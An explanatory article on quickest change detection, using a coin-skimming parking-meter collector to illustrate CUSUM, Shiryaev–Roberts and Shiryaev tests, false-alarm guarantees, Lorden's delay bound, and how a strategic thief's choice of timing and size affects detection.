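# Quickest change detection when a strategic agent chooses when to change

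## Watching a stream for a change, and what a strategic agent can choose

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with monitoring data as they arrive and raising an alarm soon after their distribution changes, without many false alarms. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart introduced charts for spotting a production process that had gone wrong. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists more recent uses, including detecting the onset of an epidemic, failing machines, broken network links and intruders in computer systems. Most of the theory fits epidemics and machines better than intruders, because an intruder chooses when to start and how much to do, and may know a good deal about the alarm.

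### A stream of coins

A parking-meter mechanic employed by the city of Buffalo, New York, was an intruder of this kind. He stole quarters from the city's meters every working day for more than eight years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Time's *Parking Meter Mechanic Sentenced for Stealing $210,000 in Quarters* reported that the city discovered the theft only after its parking commissioner noticed that the new digital pay stations brought in more money than the old coin machines. Over roughly 2,000 working days, $210,000 comes to about $100 a day.

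Fraud examiners call this skimming, which means taking money before it reaches the books. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, includes 219 skimming cases. Their median duration was 12 months and their median loss was $45,000. So the Buffalo theft was unusual for how long it lasted, but not for the type of fraud.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. One collector empties the meters on one route. On honest days the collector brings in 2,000 dollars on average, and the daily total typically differs from that by about 200 dollars. Let $X_k$ be the shortfall from 2,000 dollars on day $k$, in units of 200 dollars, so that a day 100 dollars short gives $X_k = 0.5$ and a day 100 dollars over gives $X_k = -0.5$. The city is the monitor, which watches this stream of numbers, and the collector is the agent, whose behaviour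 produces it.

While the collector is honest, the shortfalls follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the pre-change law, with density $f_0$. If the collector starts to pocket 100 dollars a day, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation stays at 1. This is the post-change law, with density $f_1$. The change time $\nu$ is the last honest day, so $X_1, \dots, X_\nu$ follow $f_0$ and later shortfalls follow $f_1$. (Some authors define $\nu$ as the first dishonest day, which shifts formulas by one.) If $\nu = 0$, the collector steals from the start, and if $\nu = \infty$, the collector never steals.

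The monitor needs a stopping rule, which determines the day $T$ of the alarm. The decision to stop on day $n$ may use only $X_1, \dots, X_n$. If $T \le \nu$, the alarm is false and the city has accused an honest collector. Otherwise the detection delay is $T - \nu$. The damage is the total harm done between the change and the alarm, which here is 100 dollars times the delay.

Delay is expensive in practice too. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and above $1.1 million for those that ran for more than five years. Duration explains only part of that gap, because frauds by owners and executives last longer and also take more per month than those by ordinary employees.

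### False alarms against delay

To limit false alarms, the theory asks how long a rule would run if the change never came. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time to an alarm in that case, written $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the measure to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The monitor fixes a number $\gamma$, the smallest average run length it will accept, and considers only rules with

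$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \gamma .$$

With $\gamma = 1000$ working days, and a restart after each alarm, an honest collector faces a baseless investigation about once every four years.

The two most extreme rules are useless. A monitor that raises an alarm on every observation catches a change on the first dishonest day, but its average run length is a single day. A monitor that never raises an alarm never accuses anyone falsely, but its delay is infinite. A careless problem statement can still make the first rule optimal. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, note that if the monitor tolerates a high enough probability of false alarm, stopping at once solves the problem with zero delay. The limit on false alarms must be strict enough to rule out this trivial solution.

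The simplest rule that uses the data falls in between. It raises the alarm on the first day whose shortfall exceeds a fixed limit, and is essentially Shewhart's chart. Without skimming, the shortfall exceeds a limit of 2.33 about once in 100 days, so the average run length is 100. On a day with a 100-dollar skim, it exceeds the limit with probability 0.034, so the thief lasts 30 days on average and takes 3,000 dollars. If an investigation every 100 days is too frequent for the city, it can raise the limit to 3.09, which increases the average run length to 1,000. The thief then lasts about 208 days and takes nearly 21,000 dollars.

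Tests that combine today's figure with earlier ones do much better, but they still face the same choice between fast detection and few false alarms. The two standard ones are CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a run in which the mean of a normal stream moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a shift far too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM catches the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, and a single run is a poor guide to the average. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot the same shift with a different test and threshold, and there detection takes about 500 observations.

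The average run length doesn't show how false alarms are spread over time. Suppose the city raises the alarm on day 1 if $X_1$ is positive, and otherwise on day $2\gamma - 1$ regardless of the data. The average run length is $\gamma$, as required, but half of honest collectors come under suspicion on their first day. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky regard the measure as adequate only when the time to a false alarm is roughly geometric, meaning that the risk is about the same every day. For independent observations and large $\gamma$, the popular tests do behave this way. The chance of a false alarm within $m$ days is then about $1 - e^{-m/\gamma}$. If $\gamma = 1000$, which is four working years of 250 days, the chance is about 22% in a single working year.

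### How fast evidence accumulates

The natural way to weigh one day's figure $x$ as evidence against the collector is the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$, which is the probability of that figure if the skimming has begun divided by its probability if it has not. Neyman and Pearson showed that, for a single observation, no other way of using the figure is better at separating two known distributions.

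For a normal variable with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to $\mu$, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2} = \mu x - \frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, a day that is 300 dollars short ($x = 1.5$) has a likelihood ratio of $e^{0.625}$, or about 1.9, which is mild evidence of theft. An ordinary day ($x = 0$) has a ratio of about 0.88, which is slight evidence of honesty. Since the observations are independent, the ratios of successive days multiply and their logarithms add.

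The average of this logarithm after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new law from the old one:

$$D(f_1\|f_0) = \int \big[\log f_1(x) - \log f_0(x)\big]\,f_1(x)\,dx .$$

In the normal case there's no need to do the integral. After the change $X$ averages $\mu$, so $\mu X - \mu^2/2$ averages $\mu^2 - \mu^2/2 = \mu^2/2$. Before the change $X$ averages 0, and the same expression averages $-\mu^2/2$. So the running total drifts down while the collector is honest and up once the skimming starts, and tests look for that turn. (The two drifts have equal size here by the symmetry of the example. In general, as Xie and colleagues set out, the downward drift is the divergence taken the other way round, $D(f_0\|f_1)$, and the two can differ.)

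The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a thief who takes a fifth as much leaves only a twenty-fifth of the evidence each day. A skim of 100 dollars a day has $\mu = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.125 per day, while a skim of 20 dollars has $\mu = 0.1$ and a divergence of 0.005. Each day's log-likelihood ratio also has a standard deviation of $\mu$, so over $n$ days the drift adds up to $n\mu^2/2$ while the random scatter grows to $\mu\sqrt{n}$. The drift overtakes the scatter only at $n = 4/\mu^2$, which is 16 days for the larger skim and 400 for the smaller, so nobody can see the 0.1 shift in a plot.

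The theory usually assumes that the divergence is positive and finite. If it were zero, the two laws would be identical and no change could be detected. If it is infinite, the new law can typically produce observations that are impossible under the old one, so a single observation may reveal the agent's change.

### The standard model

The textbook version of the problem puts these pieces together with four assumptions. The observations are independent of each other. The monitor knows both $f_0$ and $f_1$. There is one change, and it is permanent. And whatever causes the change ignores the monitor. Under the first three, the joint density of the first $n$ observations, for $n > \nu$, is

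$$\prod_{k=1}^{\nu} f_0(X_k)\;\times\prod_{k=\nu+1}^{n} f_1(X_k),$$

and the only thing the monitor doesn't know is $\nu$.

One can treat $\nu$ as random, with a known distribution, or as a fixed unknown number. In the second case, no rule that meets the false-alarm constraint minimizes the expected delay for every possible $\nu$, so theorists judge a rule by its worst case. Lorden's and Pollak's criteria define that worst case differently.

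The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, makes it explicit by imagining that "nature" looks at the record so far at every instant and then decides, with some probability, whether to switch laws. In much of the literature, that probability doesn't depend on the record. Moustakides objects that this is false in many applications, because the observations often carry information about the events that trigger a change. The assumption is probably close enough for a worn bearing, but it is hard to defend for a collector who handles the coins every day.

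Papers on adversaries who know about the detector make the same criticism more bluntly. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) write that traditional analyses typically assume that adversaries are unaware of the detector and so cannot adjust to it. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) starts from the same point.

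### What the agent can choose

A dishonest collector may have one or more of several powers, each of which violates a different assumption of the standard model.

The collector can choose when to start stealing. After watching the coins come in for months, the collector can wait for a run of unusually good days and start then, so that the first thefts only bring the totals back to normal. The change time then depends on the data. Nature can choose the change time this way in Moustakides's version, which the usual model doesn't allow.

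The collector also chooses the size of the change, $\mu$, by deciding how many quarters to take. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, study a thief who repeatedly steals amounts small enough to pass for natural fluctuation. One of their examples is stealing a single coin from each of a transit agency's fare boxes. The thief's daily income is proportional to $\mu$ and the daily evidence to $\mu^2$, so smaller thefts bring in less money but leave less evidence per dollar stolen. The agent in Ramtin and colleagues' model adjusts the size of the change to the monitor's $\gamma$.

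The collector can also choose how long to skim, and might skim only for the ten days before a holiday. A slow test will eventually detect a permanent change, but if the skimming lasts ten days, an alarm on the eleventh comes after takings have returned to normal and the money is gone. Average delay is then the wrong measure, and *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) replaces it with the probability that the alarm falls within a fixed window after an episode begins, while keeping the constraint on the average run length.

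The collector can also vary the amount stolen each day. The theft could start at 10 dollars and rise slowly over a year, or happen only on busy Saturdays, or only on the best days, which would narrow the spread of the takings as well as lower their mean. This is a choice of form, and it makes the $f_1$ in the city's formula a guess. The collector might choose a complicated form to confuse the city, but such changes also arise without any agent. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies a stream that passes through several temporary phases of unknown length before it settles into its final distribution, much as a power grid does after losing a line.

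This assumes that $X_k$ is the true count. If the collector also fills in the count sheet, the city is watching numbers that the collector wrote. Tampering is common. ACFE found no concealment in only 11% of its cases, while 39% involved fraudulent physical documents and 14% involved altered transactions in the accounting system. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) models a milder case where an adversary controls some sensors and the rest report accurately. It considers the worst case over the adversary's behaviour for both the false-alarm constraint and the delay, because corrupted sensors can also set off alarms when nothing has changed. A crooked collector could use such false alarms to frame a colleague or make the city distrust its test. Buffalo's digital pay stations helped because they gave the city figures from machines that the mechanic was not robbing.

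The last power is knowledge, which can be of the test alone or also of its current state. A collector who knows only the test, for example that the city investigates after a shortfall of 3.09 standard deviations or that it has set $\gamma$ at 1,000 days, can plan a theft in advance but can't tell how close the city is to an alarm on a given morning. Knowing the current state helps much more, because the collector can steal while the running total is low and hold back when it nears the threshold. The collector may not need access to the city's records to do this. In Ekström and colleagues' model, the victim sees only the account balance, which mixes theft with natural fluctuation, and isn't sure that a thief exists, while the thief sees the theft and the fluctuation separately. A collector with the same information as that thief, who also knows the city's test, can calculate its running total.

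## How the standard tests work and what they guarantee

A collector can follow the city's running total with one line of arithmetic a day. To keep the numbers easy to check, the examples below use a thief who takes 200 dollars a day, more than before. The shift is then $\mu = 1$, and the log-likelihood ratio of day $k$ is $Z_k = X_k - \tfrac12$, which averages $-\tfrac12$ on honest days and $+\tfrac12$ on dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio is $\Lambda_k = e^{Z_k}$.

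### Four stopping rules

In its general form, Shewhart's rule raises the alarm on the first day when $\Lambda_k$ exceeds a limit. For a shift in a normal mean, the ratio rises with the shortfall, so this is the same as the fixed limit on the day's shortfall. Xie and colleagues note that, among rules with the same rate of false alarms, Shewhart's has the best chance of catching a change on the first observation after it. A theft that takes weeks to show calls for a different criterion.

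Page's 1954 paper, the source of the average run length, also proposed a test that keeps the earlier days' figures. Let $S_n = Z_1 + \dots + Z_n$. This sum is lowest at about the change time, when its drift turns upward. Page's statistic is the rise since the lowest point so far, which one can update day by day:

$$W_n = S_n - \min_{0\le k\le n} S_k = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0 .$$

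CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") raises the alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Without the reset at zero, a collector who had been honest for a year would have built up a large negative total, and could then steal for about another year before the total returned to zero.

The Shiryaev–Roberts test takes a sum where CUSUM takes a maximum. For every day $k$ on which the theft might have begun, it multiplies together the likelihood ratios from day $k$ to today, and then it adds up the products:

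$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{i=k}^{n}\Lambda_i = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\Lambda_n, \qquad R_0 = 0 .$$

The 1 in the recursion represents the newest candidate, a theft that begins today. The test raises an alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky credit the test to A. N. Shiryaev, who studied a change in the drift of Brownian motion in 1961 and 1963, and to S. W. Roberts, who independently studied a shift in the mean of a normal distribution in 1966. M. Pollak named it after both men in 1985.

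Here are both statistics on eight days of invented takings. The collector starts stealing on day 5. The CUSUM threshold is 3, which is far too low for real use but keeps the example short.

| Day | Shortfall (dollars) | $X$ | $Z = X - 0.5$ | CUSUM $W$ | Shiryaev–Roberts $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −220 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
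| 4 | −80 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 320 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 380 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 32.4 |
| 8 | 240 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 67.2 |

$W$ rises slightly on day 3 and returns to zero on day 4. It climbs from day 5, stalls for a day, and passes 3 on day 8, after four days of theft and 800 dollars of damage. No single day comes close to a Shewhart limit of 2.33. CUSUM also estimates when the theft began. Day 4 is the most likely last honest day because $W$ was last at zero then, and $W_n$ is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting days.

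Shiryaev's own rule is Bayesian, so it needs a prior distribution for the change time. Suppose that on each day an honest collector turns dishonest with probability $\rho$. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability $p_n$ that the theft has already begun:

$$p_n = \frac{\tilde p\,\Lambda_n}{\tilde p\,\Lambda_n + 1 - \tilde p}, \qquad \tilde p = p_{n-1} + (1-p_{n-1})\rho, \qquad p_0 = 0 .$$

The rule raises the alarm when $p_n$ reaches a threshold. With $\rho = 0.01$ and the takings above, $p_n$ is about 1% after day 4 and 41% after day 8. An alarm at probability $p_n$ is false with probability $1 - p_n$, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1%. Shiryaev proved that, if the prior is right, no rule with the same probability of false alarm has a shorter average delay. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the odds $p_n/(1-p_n)$ divided by $\rho$ converge to $R_n$, the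 statistic used in the Shiryaev–Roberts test.

The trouble is the prior. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that for a small permitted false-alarm probability $\alpha$ the delay is roughly

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(f_1\|f_0) + |\log(1-\rho)|},$$

so the passage of time counts as evidence alongside the data. With $\rho = 0.01$ the calendar contributes about 0.01 a day. Against the 200-dollar thief, whose thefts contribute 0.5 a day, that hardly matters. Against a thief who takes 20 dollars, the takings contribute only 0.005, and the calendar supplies two thirds of the evidence. But a collector picks the date, so the city has no known rate to use for $\rho$.

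### Proving the false-alarm guarantee

The other tests need no prior, and the limit on their false alarms has a short proof. In the proof, an inspector bets against the collector's honesty. Every morning the inspector adds one dollar to the stake, and every evening the day's likelihood ratio multiplies the whole stake. After $n$ days the stake is $R_n$.

If the collector is honest, the bet is fair, because the likelihood ratio averages one:

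$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[\Lambda_n] = \int \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,f_0(x)\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1 .$$

Given everything up to yesterday, the expected value of $R_n$ is therefore $1 + R_{n-1}$. On average, the stake grows only by the dollar that the inspector put in, so $R_n - n$ has no expected drift. Such a process is called a martingale, and the optional stopping theorem implies that no choice of when to quit, before a fixed deadline, can change its average.

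Let $T$ be the first day on which $R_n \ge A$, and let the inspector quit on day $T$ or on day $n$, whichever comes first. Write $T \wedge n$ for that day. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T\wedge n] = \mathbb{E}_\infty[R_{T\wedge n}] \ge A\;\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le n).$$

The equality is the martingale property. The inequality holds because the stake is never negative and is at least $A$ if the alarm has come. Now let $n$ grow. The left side tends to the average run length and the right side to $A$ times the probability that the alarm ever comes. If the alarm is certain to come eventually, the average run length is at least $A$. If it isn't certain, the average run length is infinite. Either way,

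$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge A .$$

CUSUM's guarantee comes from the same bet. When $W_n$ is above zero, $e^{W_n}$ is the largest of the products that add up to $R_n$, so it can't exceed $R_n$. On day 8 of the example, $e^{W_n}$ is about 22 and $R_n$ is 67. (When $W_n = 0$, $e^{W_n}$ is 1 and $R_n$ may be smaller, as on days 1 and 2, but CUSUM never raises an alarm at zero.) So $R_n$ reaches $e^h$ no later than CUSUM reaches $h$, and CUSUM's average run length is at least $e^h$. A city that requires an average run length of at least $\gamma$ can always use $A = \gamma$ or $h = \log\gamma$.

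These thresholds guarantee the required average run length, but they are higher than necessary. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the integral equations for the two tests numerically. For $\mu = 1$ and an average run length of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts needs a threshold of 5,604 instead of 10,000, and CUSUM needs $e^h = 1{,}574$, or $h = 7.36$ instead of 9.21. By the martingale identity, $R$ must average 10,000 at the alarm. A threshold of 5,604 achieves this because the last day's jump usually carries $R$ well past the threshold. CUSUM's threshold can be lower still because CUSUM also overshoots, and its statistic is only the largest of the products that $R$ adds up.

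The proof requires the correct law for honest behaviour, but it doesn't require $f_1$ to be right. Any density in the numerator integrates to one, so a city that is quite mistaken about how collectors steal still gets the average run length it asked for, but takes longer to detect theft. The days don't have to be independent either, as long as each day's ratio averages one given the days before it.

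### Why the best delay grows like log γ

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first theory of how short the delay can be for a given $\gamma$. Lorden measured a rule by its expected delay in the worst case, over both the change time and the observations before it. As $\gamma$ grows, the best achievable value satisfies

$$\text{best worst-case delay} \;\sim\; \frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)},$$

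where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Informally, a monitor that can afford one false alarm in $\gamma$ days has to wait for evidence worth odds of about $\gamma$ to 1. Each day of theft adds $D(f_1\|f_0)$ to the logarithm of the odds, on average, so the wait is $\log\gamma$ divided by that amount.

One half of the result says that CUSUM achieves this delay. The worst time for a change is the very start, because $W$ can't fall below zero. A theft that begins later finds the total at zero or higher, with no further to climb. So take $\nu = 0$ and set $h = \log\gamma$. The unreset sum $S_n$ never exceeds $W_n$, which means that CUSUM raises its alarm no later than the day $\tau$ on which $S_n$ first reaches $h$. Wald's identity says that the expected sum at a stopping time is the average step times the expected number of steps:

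$$\mathbb{E}_0[S_\tau] = D(f_1\|f_0)\;\mathbb{E}_0[\tau].$$

At that moment $S_\tau$ equals $h$ plus a small overshoot, so the expected delay is at most $(\log\gamma + \text{overshoot})/D(f_1\|f_0)$.

It is harder to prove that no rule can do better. Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch an argument for this by T. L. Lai. If a rule has an average run length of at least $\gamma$, there must be some day after which, if no alarm has come yet, the chance of a false alarm in the next $m$ days is at most $m/\gamma$. Otherwise every window of $m$ days would carry a higher risk, the first alarm would come within fewer than $\gamma/m$ windows on average, and the average run length would be below $\gamma$.

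Now let the theft begin at the start of that quiet window. Theft makes suspicious data more likely, but only by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio. As long as the log-likelihood ratio over the window stays below some level $V$, the chance of an alarm can't grow by more than a factor of $e^V$. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{alarm within } m \text{ days of the change}) \;\le\; e^{V}\frac{m}{\gamma} + \mathbb{P}(\text{log-likelihood ratio reaches } V \text{ within } m \text{ days}).$$

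For a small $\delta$, let the window be slightly shorter than Lorden's delay, $m = (1-\delta)\log\gamma / D(f_1\|f_0)$, and let $V = (1-\delta^2)\log\gamma$. The evidence in the window averages $(1-\delta)\log\gamma$, which is below $V$ by a fixed proportion, so the last term goes to zero by the law of large numbers. The first term equals $m\,\gamma^{-\delta^2}$, which also goes to zero because $m$ grows only logarithmically in $\gamma$. For large $\gamma$, the probability of an alarm within $m$ days is therefore close to zero, and the expected delay can't be much shorter than $m$.

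The monitor can therefore make false alarms much rarer with little extra delay. Making them ten times rarer adds $\log 10 / 0.5$, or 4.6 days, to the time needed to detect the 200-dollar thief. Moustakides and colleagues' exact figures agree, with CUSUM's worst-case delay rising from 10.25 days at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ to 14.83 at $\gamma = 10{,}000$. The table compares their figures with those for Shewhart's rule, which follow directly from the normal distribution.

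| Theft per day | $\gamma$ (days) | Shewhart delay | CUSUM delay | Shiryaev–Roberts delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars ($\mu = 0.5$) | 1,000 | 208 | 30.6 | 34.1 |
| 100 dollars | 10,000 | 1,555 | 48.6 | 52.3 |
| 200 dollars ($\mu = 1$) | 1,000 | 55 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| 200 dollars | 10,000 | 305 | 14.8 | 15.7 |

The thief who takes 100 dollars a day steals nearly 21,000 dollars in total under Shewhart's rule but about 3,060 under CUSUM, which raises no more false alarms than Shewhart's rule does. Shewhart's rule also deteriorates much faster than CUSUM as $\gamma$ rises, because a higher limit on a single day's figure excludes most of the evidence.

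CUSUM beats Shiryaev–Roberts throughout the table because it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. Shiryaev–Roberts is the best test when the change comes only after a long series of false alarms and restarts, but its advantage there is slight. For the 100-dollar thief and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, its average delay in that situation is 27.4 days, compared with 28.0 for CUSUM.

### Exact formulas for Brownian motion

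Lorden's law describes how the delay grows, but its estimate of the delay itself can be some way off. For $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$ it gives 18.4 days, but the true delay is 14.8 days. Exact formulas exist if the monitor watches continuously instead of once a day. The cumulative shortfall is then a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any period is normal with variance equal to the length of the period. It has no drift before the change and drifts up at rate $\mu$ afterwards. Because the path is continuous, it can't jump over the threshold, so there is no overshoot.

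The CUSUM statistic then drifts at $-\mu^2/2$ before the change and $+\mu^2/2$ after it, with variance $\mu^2$ per unit of time, and it reflects at zero. Let $g(y)$ be the expected time until the alarm when the statistic stands at $y$ and no change ever comes. The standard equation for such a waiting time is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2}\,g''(y) - \frac{\mu^2}{2}\,g'(y) = -1, \qquad g'(0) = 0, \quad g(h) = 0 .$$

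The first boundary condition expresses the reflection at zero, and the second says that at $h$ the wait is over. The solution has $g'(y) = \frac{2}{\mu^2}(1 - e^{y})$, and integrating from 0 to $h$ gives the average run length $g(0)$. With the sign of the drift reversed, the same steps give the delay from an immediate change, which is again the worst case:

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{h} - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

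The average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows nearly linearly, which is the simplest form of Lorden's law.

For $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the first formula requires $e^h - h - 1 = 5{,}000$, so $h \approx 8.52$. The second gives a delay of $2(0.0002 + 8.52 - 1)$, or about 15.0 days. The city would accuse an honest collector about once every 40 working years, and a thief who takes 200 dollars a day would take about 3,000 dollars before being detected. The daily version of the test uses a lower threshold, 7.36, to make up for the overshoot, and has almost the same delay, 14.8 days.

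The formulas also show where the missing three days went. For large $h$ the average run length is close to $2e^h/\mu^2$, so the delay is close to

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\log\gamma + \log\frac{\mu^2}{2} - 1\right).$$

Lorden's law keeps only the $\log\gamma$ term. The terms it drops are negligible if $\mu$ stays fixed while $\gamma$ grows, but the law fails when a thief makes $\mu$ smaller as $\gamma$ rises, the case Ramtin and colleagues study.

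### What an average run length does not promise

False alarms often come well before the average run length $\gamma$. Their times are roughly exponential, so half come before $0.69\gamma$ and one in ten before $0.105\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$ days, one honest collector in ten is falsely accused within a little over four years, and someone who stays honest through a 30-year career has a 53% chance of at least one false alarm. False-alarm rates also add up across streams, so a city that runs the same test on 100 independent routes should expect a false alarm about every 100 days.

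That pattern can fail when observations depend on one another. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky discuss a stricter requirement that, at every moment, given no alarm so far, the probability of a false alarm in the next $m$ observations must be at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, this rules out the test that flags half of all honest collectors on their first day.

The guarantee also depends on the honest law, and a small error in it can greatly shorten the time between false alarms. Suppose that honest takings average 1,990 dollars, but the city has assumed 2,000. The CUSUM statistic then drifts down at 0.45 a day instead of 0.5. With that drift, and with $h$ still at 8.52, the Brownian equation gives an average run length of about 5,250 days instead of 10,000. The city could easily make this mistake, because with a daily standard deviation of 200 dollars, a full year of honest data estimates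 the average with a standard error of about 13 dollars.

Even when every assumption holds, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. A long enough run of bad days takes it from zero to its threshold, and every block of that many days has the same small, nonzero probability of being such a run, so one is certain to occur eventually. The city can tolerate this if an alarm only leads to a recount of the coins, but if it leads to dismissal, the city may prefer to limit the probability of *ever* accusing an honest collector to, say, 5%.

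One test with that property drops the reset and raises the alarm when the plain sum $S_n$ reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$. In betting terms, the inspector stakes one dollar on the first morning and never adds another, and the probability that a fair bet ever multiplies that dollar by $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 3.0, the same as in the eight-day example. At that threshold, CUSUM raises a false alarm against an honest collector about once every 100 days on average, while the plain-sum test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one.

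The plain sum $S_n$ is slow to detect a theft that starts late. If the theft begins on day 1, the alarm comes after about a week. If it begins after 1,000 honest days, $S_n$ is near −500 and takes roughly 1,000 days of theft just to climb back to zero. Each day the thief waits therefore adds about a day of theft before the alarm.

Lorden's method converts a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm into a lower bound on the average run length. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, it starts a new copy of the one-sided test every day and raises the alarm as soon as any copy does. If each copy has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined rule has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, and it detects an immediate change no later than a single copy would. Applied to the plain sum with $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, this construction is CUSUM with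 threshold $\log\gamma$. The combined rule loses the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because the number of copies that can raise one is unlimited.

No better construction can keep both properties. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is below one, the risk that remains after day $\nu$ must shrink to zero as $\nu$ grows. The argument behind Lorden's law then applies with that vanishing risk in place of $m/\gamma$, and the delay for late changes grows without limit. It can at least grow slowly. Suppose the inspector divides a single dollar among all possible starting days in advance, with a share of $1/(k(k+1))$ for day $k$, and the alarm comes when the total stake reaches $1/\alpha$. The shares add up to one dollar, so the lifetime bound holds. For a theft that begins after $\nu$ honest days, the delay is roughly

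$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + 2\log\nu}{D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

With a 5% lifetime bound, a 200-dollar thief who waits 1,000 days lasts about 34 days, compared with about 15 under CUSUM at $\gamma = 10{,}000$. Waiting ten times as long would add only about nine days.

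## Choosing the moment of the change

If the detector uses a plain sum without CUSUM's reset, a thief gains about one day of theft for each honest day before starting to steal. The reset removes most of this advantage, but some moments are still better for the thief than others. How well the thief can choose the moment depends on what the thief knows, and the standard criteria for judging a stopping rule make different assumptions about that knowledge.

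### What the thief knows when choosing

Under Shiryaev's criterion, the starting date comes from a lottery that takes no account of the coins and whose odds the city knows. The city judges a rule by its average delay, given that the alarm is not false:

$$J_S(T) = \mathbb{E}[\,T-\nu \mid T>\nu\,].$$

If the city doesn't know the odds of each date, it can try to learn them from past cases. In *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, Karunamuni and Zhang study a test for a monitor that knows these odds (the prior) only in part. This helps little against a deliberate thief, because the thief can pick a date that past cases made look unlikely.

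In 1985 Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, dropped the lottery. Pollak's criterion is the average delay for the worst fixed date:

$$J_P(T) = \sup_{\nu\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu[\,T-\nu \mid T>\nu\,].$$

This thief knows the test and chooses the best date to start stealing, but must choose it before monitoring begins and so can't react to the takings.

Lorden's thief can react. The criterion takes the worst case over the date and also over everything that the city has observed up to that date:

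$$J_L(T) = \sup_{\nu,\;x_1,\dots,x_\nu} \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \,\big|\, X_1=x_1,\dots,X_\nu=x_\nu\big].$$

Here $(T-\nu)^+$ is the delay, or zero if the alarm was false. The supremum runs over every date $\nu$ and every record $x_1,\dots,x_\nu$ up to that date, ignoring any set of records with probability zero.

A crude alarm rule shows how a thief can gain by seeing the takings before deciding when to start. Suppose the city raises the alarm on day 51 if the first day's takings are short, and on day 101 if they are not. A thief who must choose in advance does best to start after day 1, and then lasts 50 or 100 days with equal probability, or 75 on average. A thief who can see the first day's takings starts only if they are not short, and so lasts 100 days.

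### One formula for the three criteria

Moustakides's 2008 paper derives all three criteria from one model, the one in which nature can consult the record before it switches laws. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability, given the record, that day $t$ is the last honest day. Moustakides splits it into two factors:

$$\pi_t = \mathbb{P}(\nu=t \mid X_1,\dots,X_t) = w_t\,p_t .$$

The weight $w_t$ is a fixed number, the overall probability of a change after day $t$. The factor $p_t$ depends on the record and averages one over honest records. If a collector has a 2% chance of turning dishonest after day 5, but does so only when that day's takings are above average, then $w_5 = 0.02$, and $p_5$ is 2 when the takings are above average and 0 otherwise.

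The average delay, given no earlier alarm, is then

$$J(T) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[\,p_t\,\mathbb{E}_t[(T-t)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_t]\,\big]}{\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[\,p_t\,\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}\,\big]} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}$ is 1 if no alarm has come by day $t$ and 0 otherwise.

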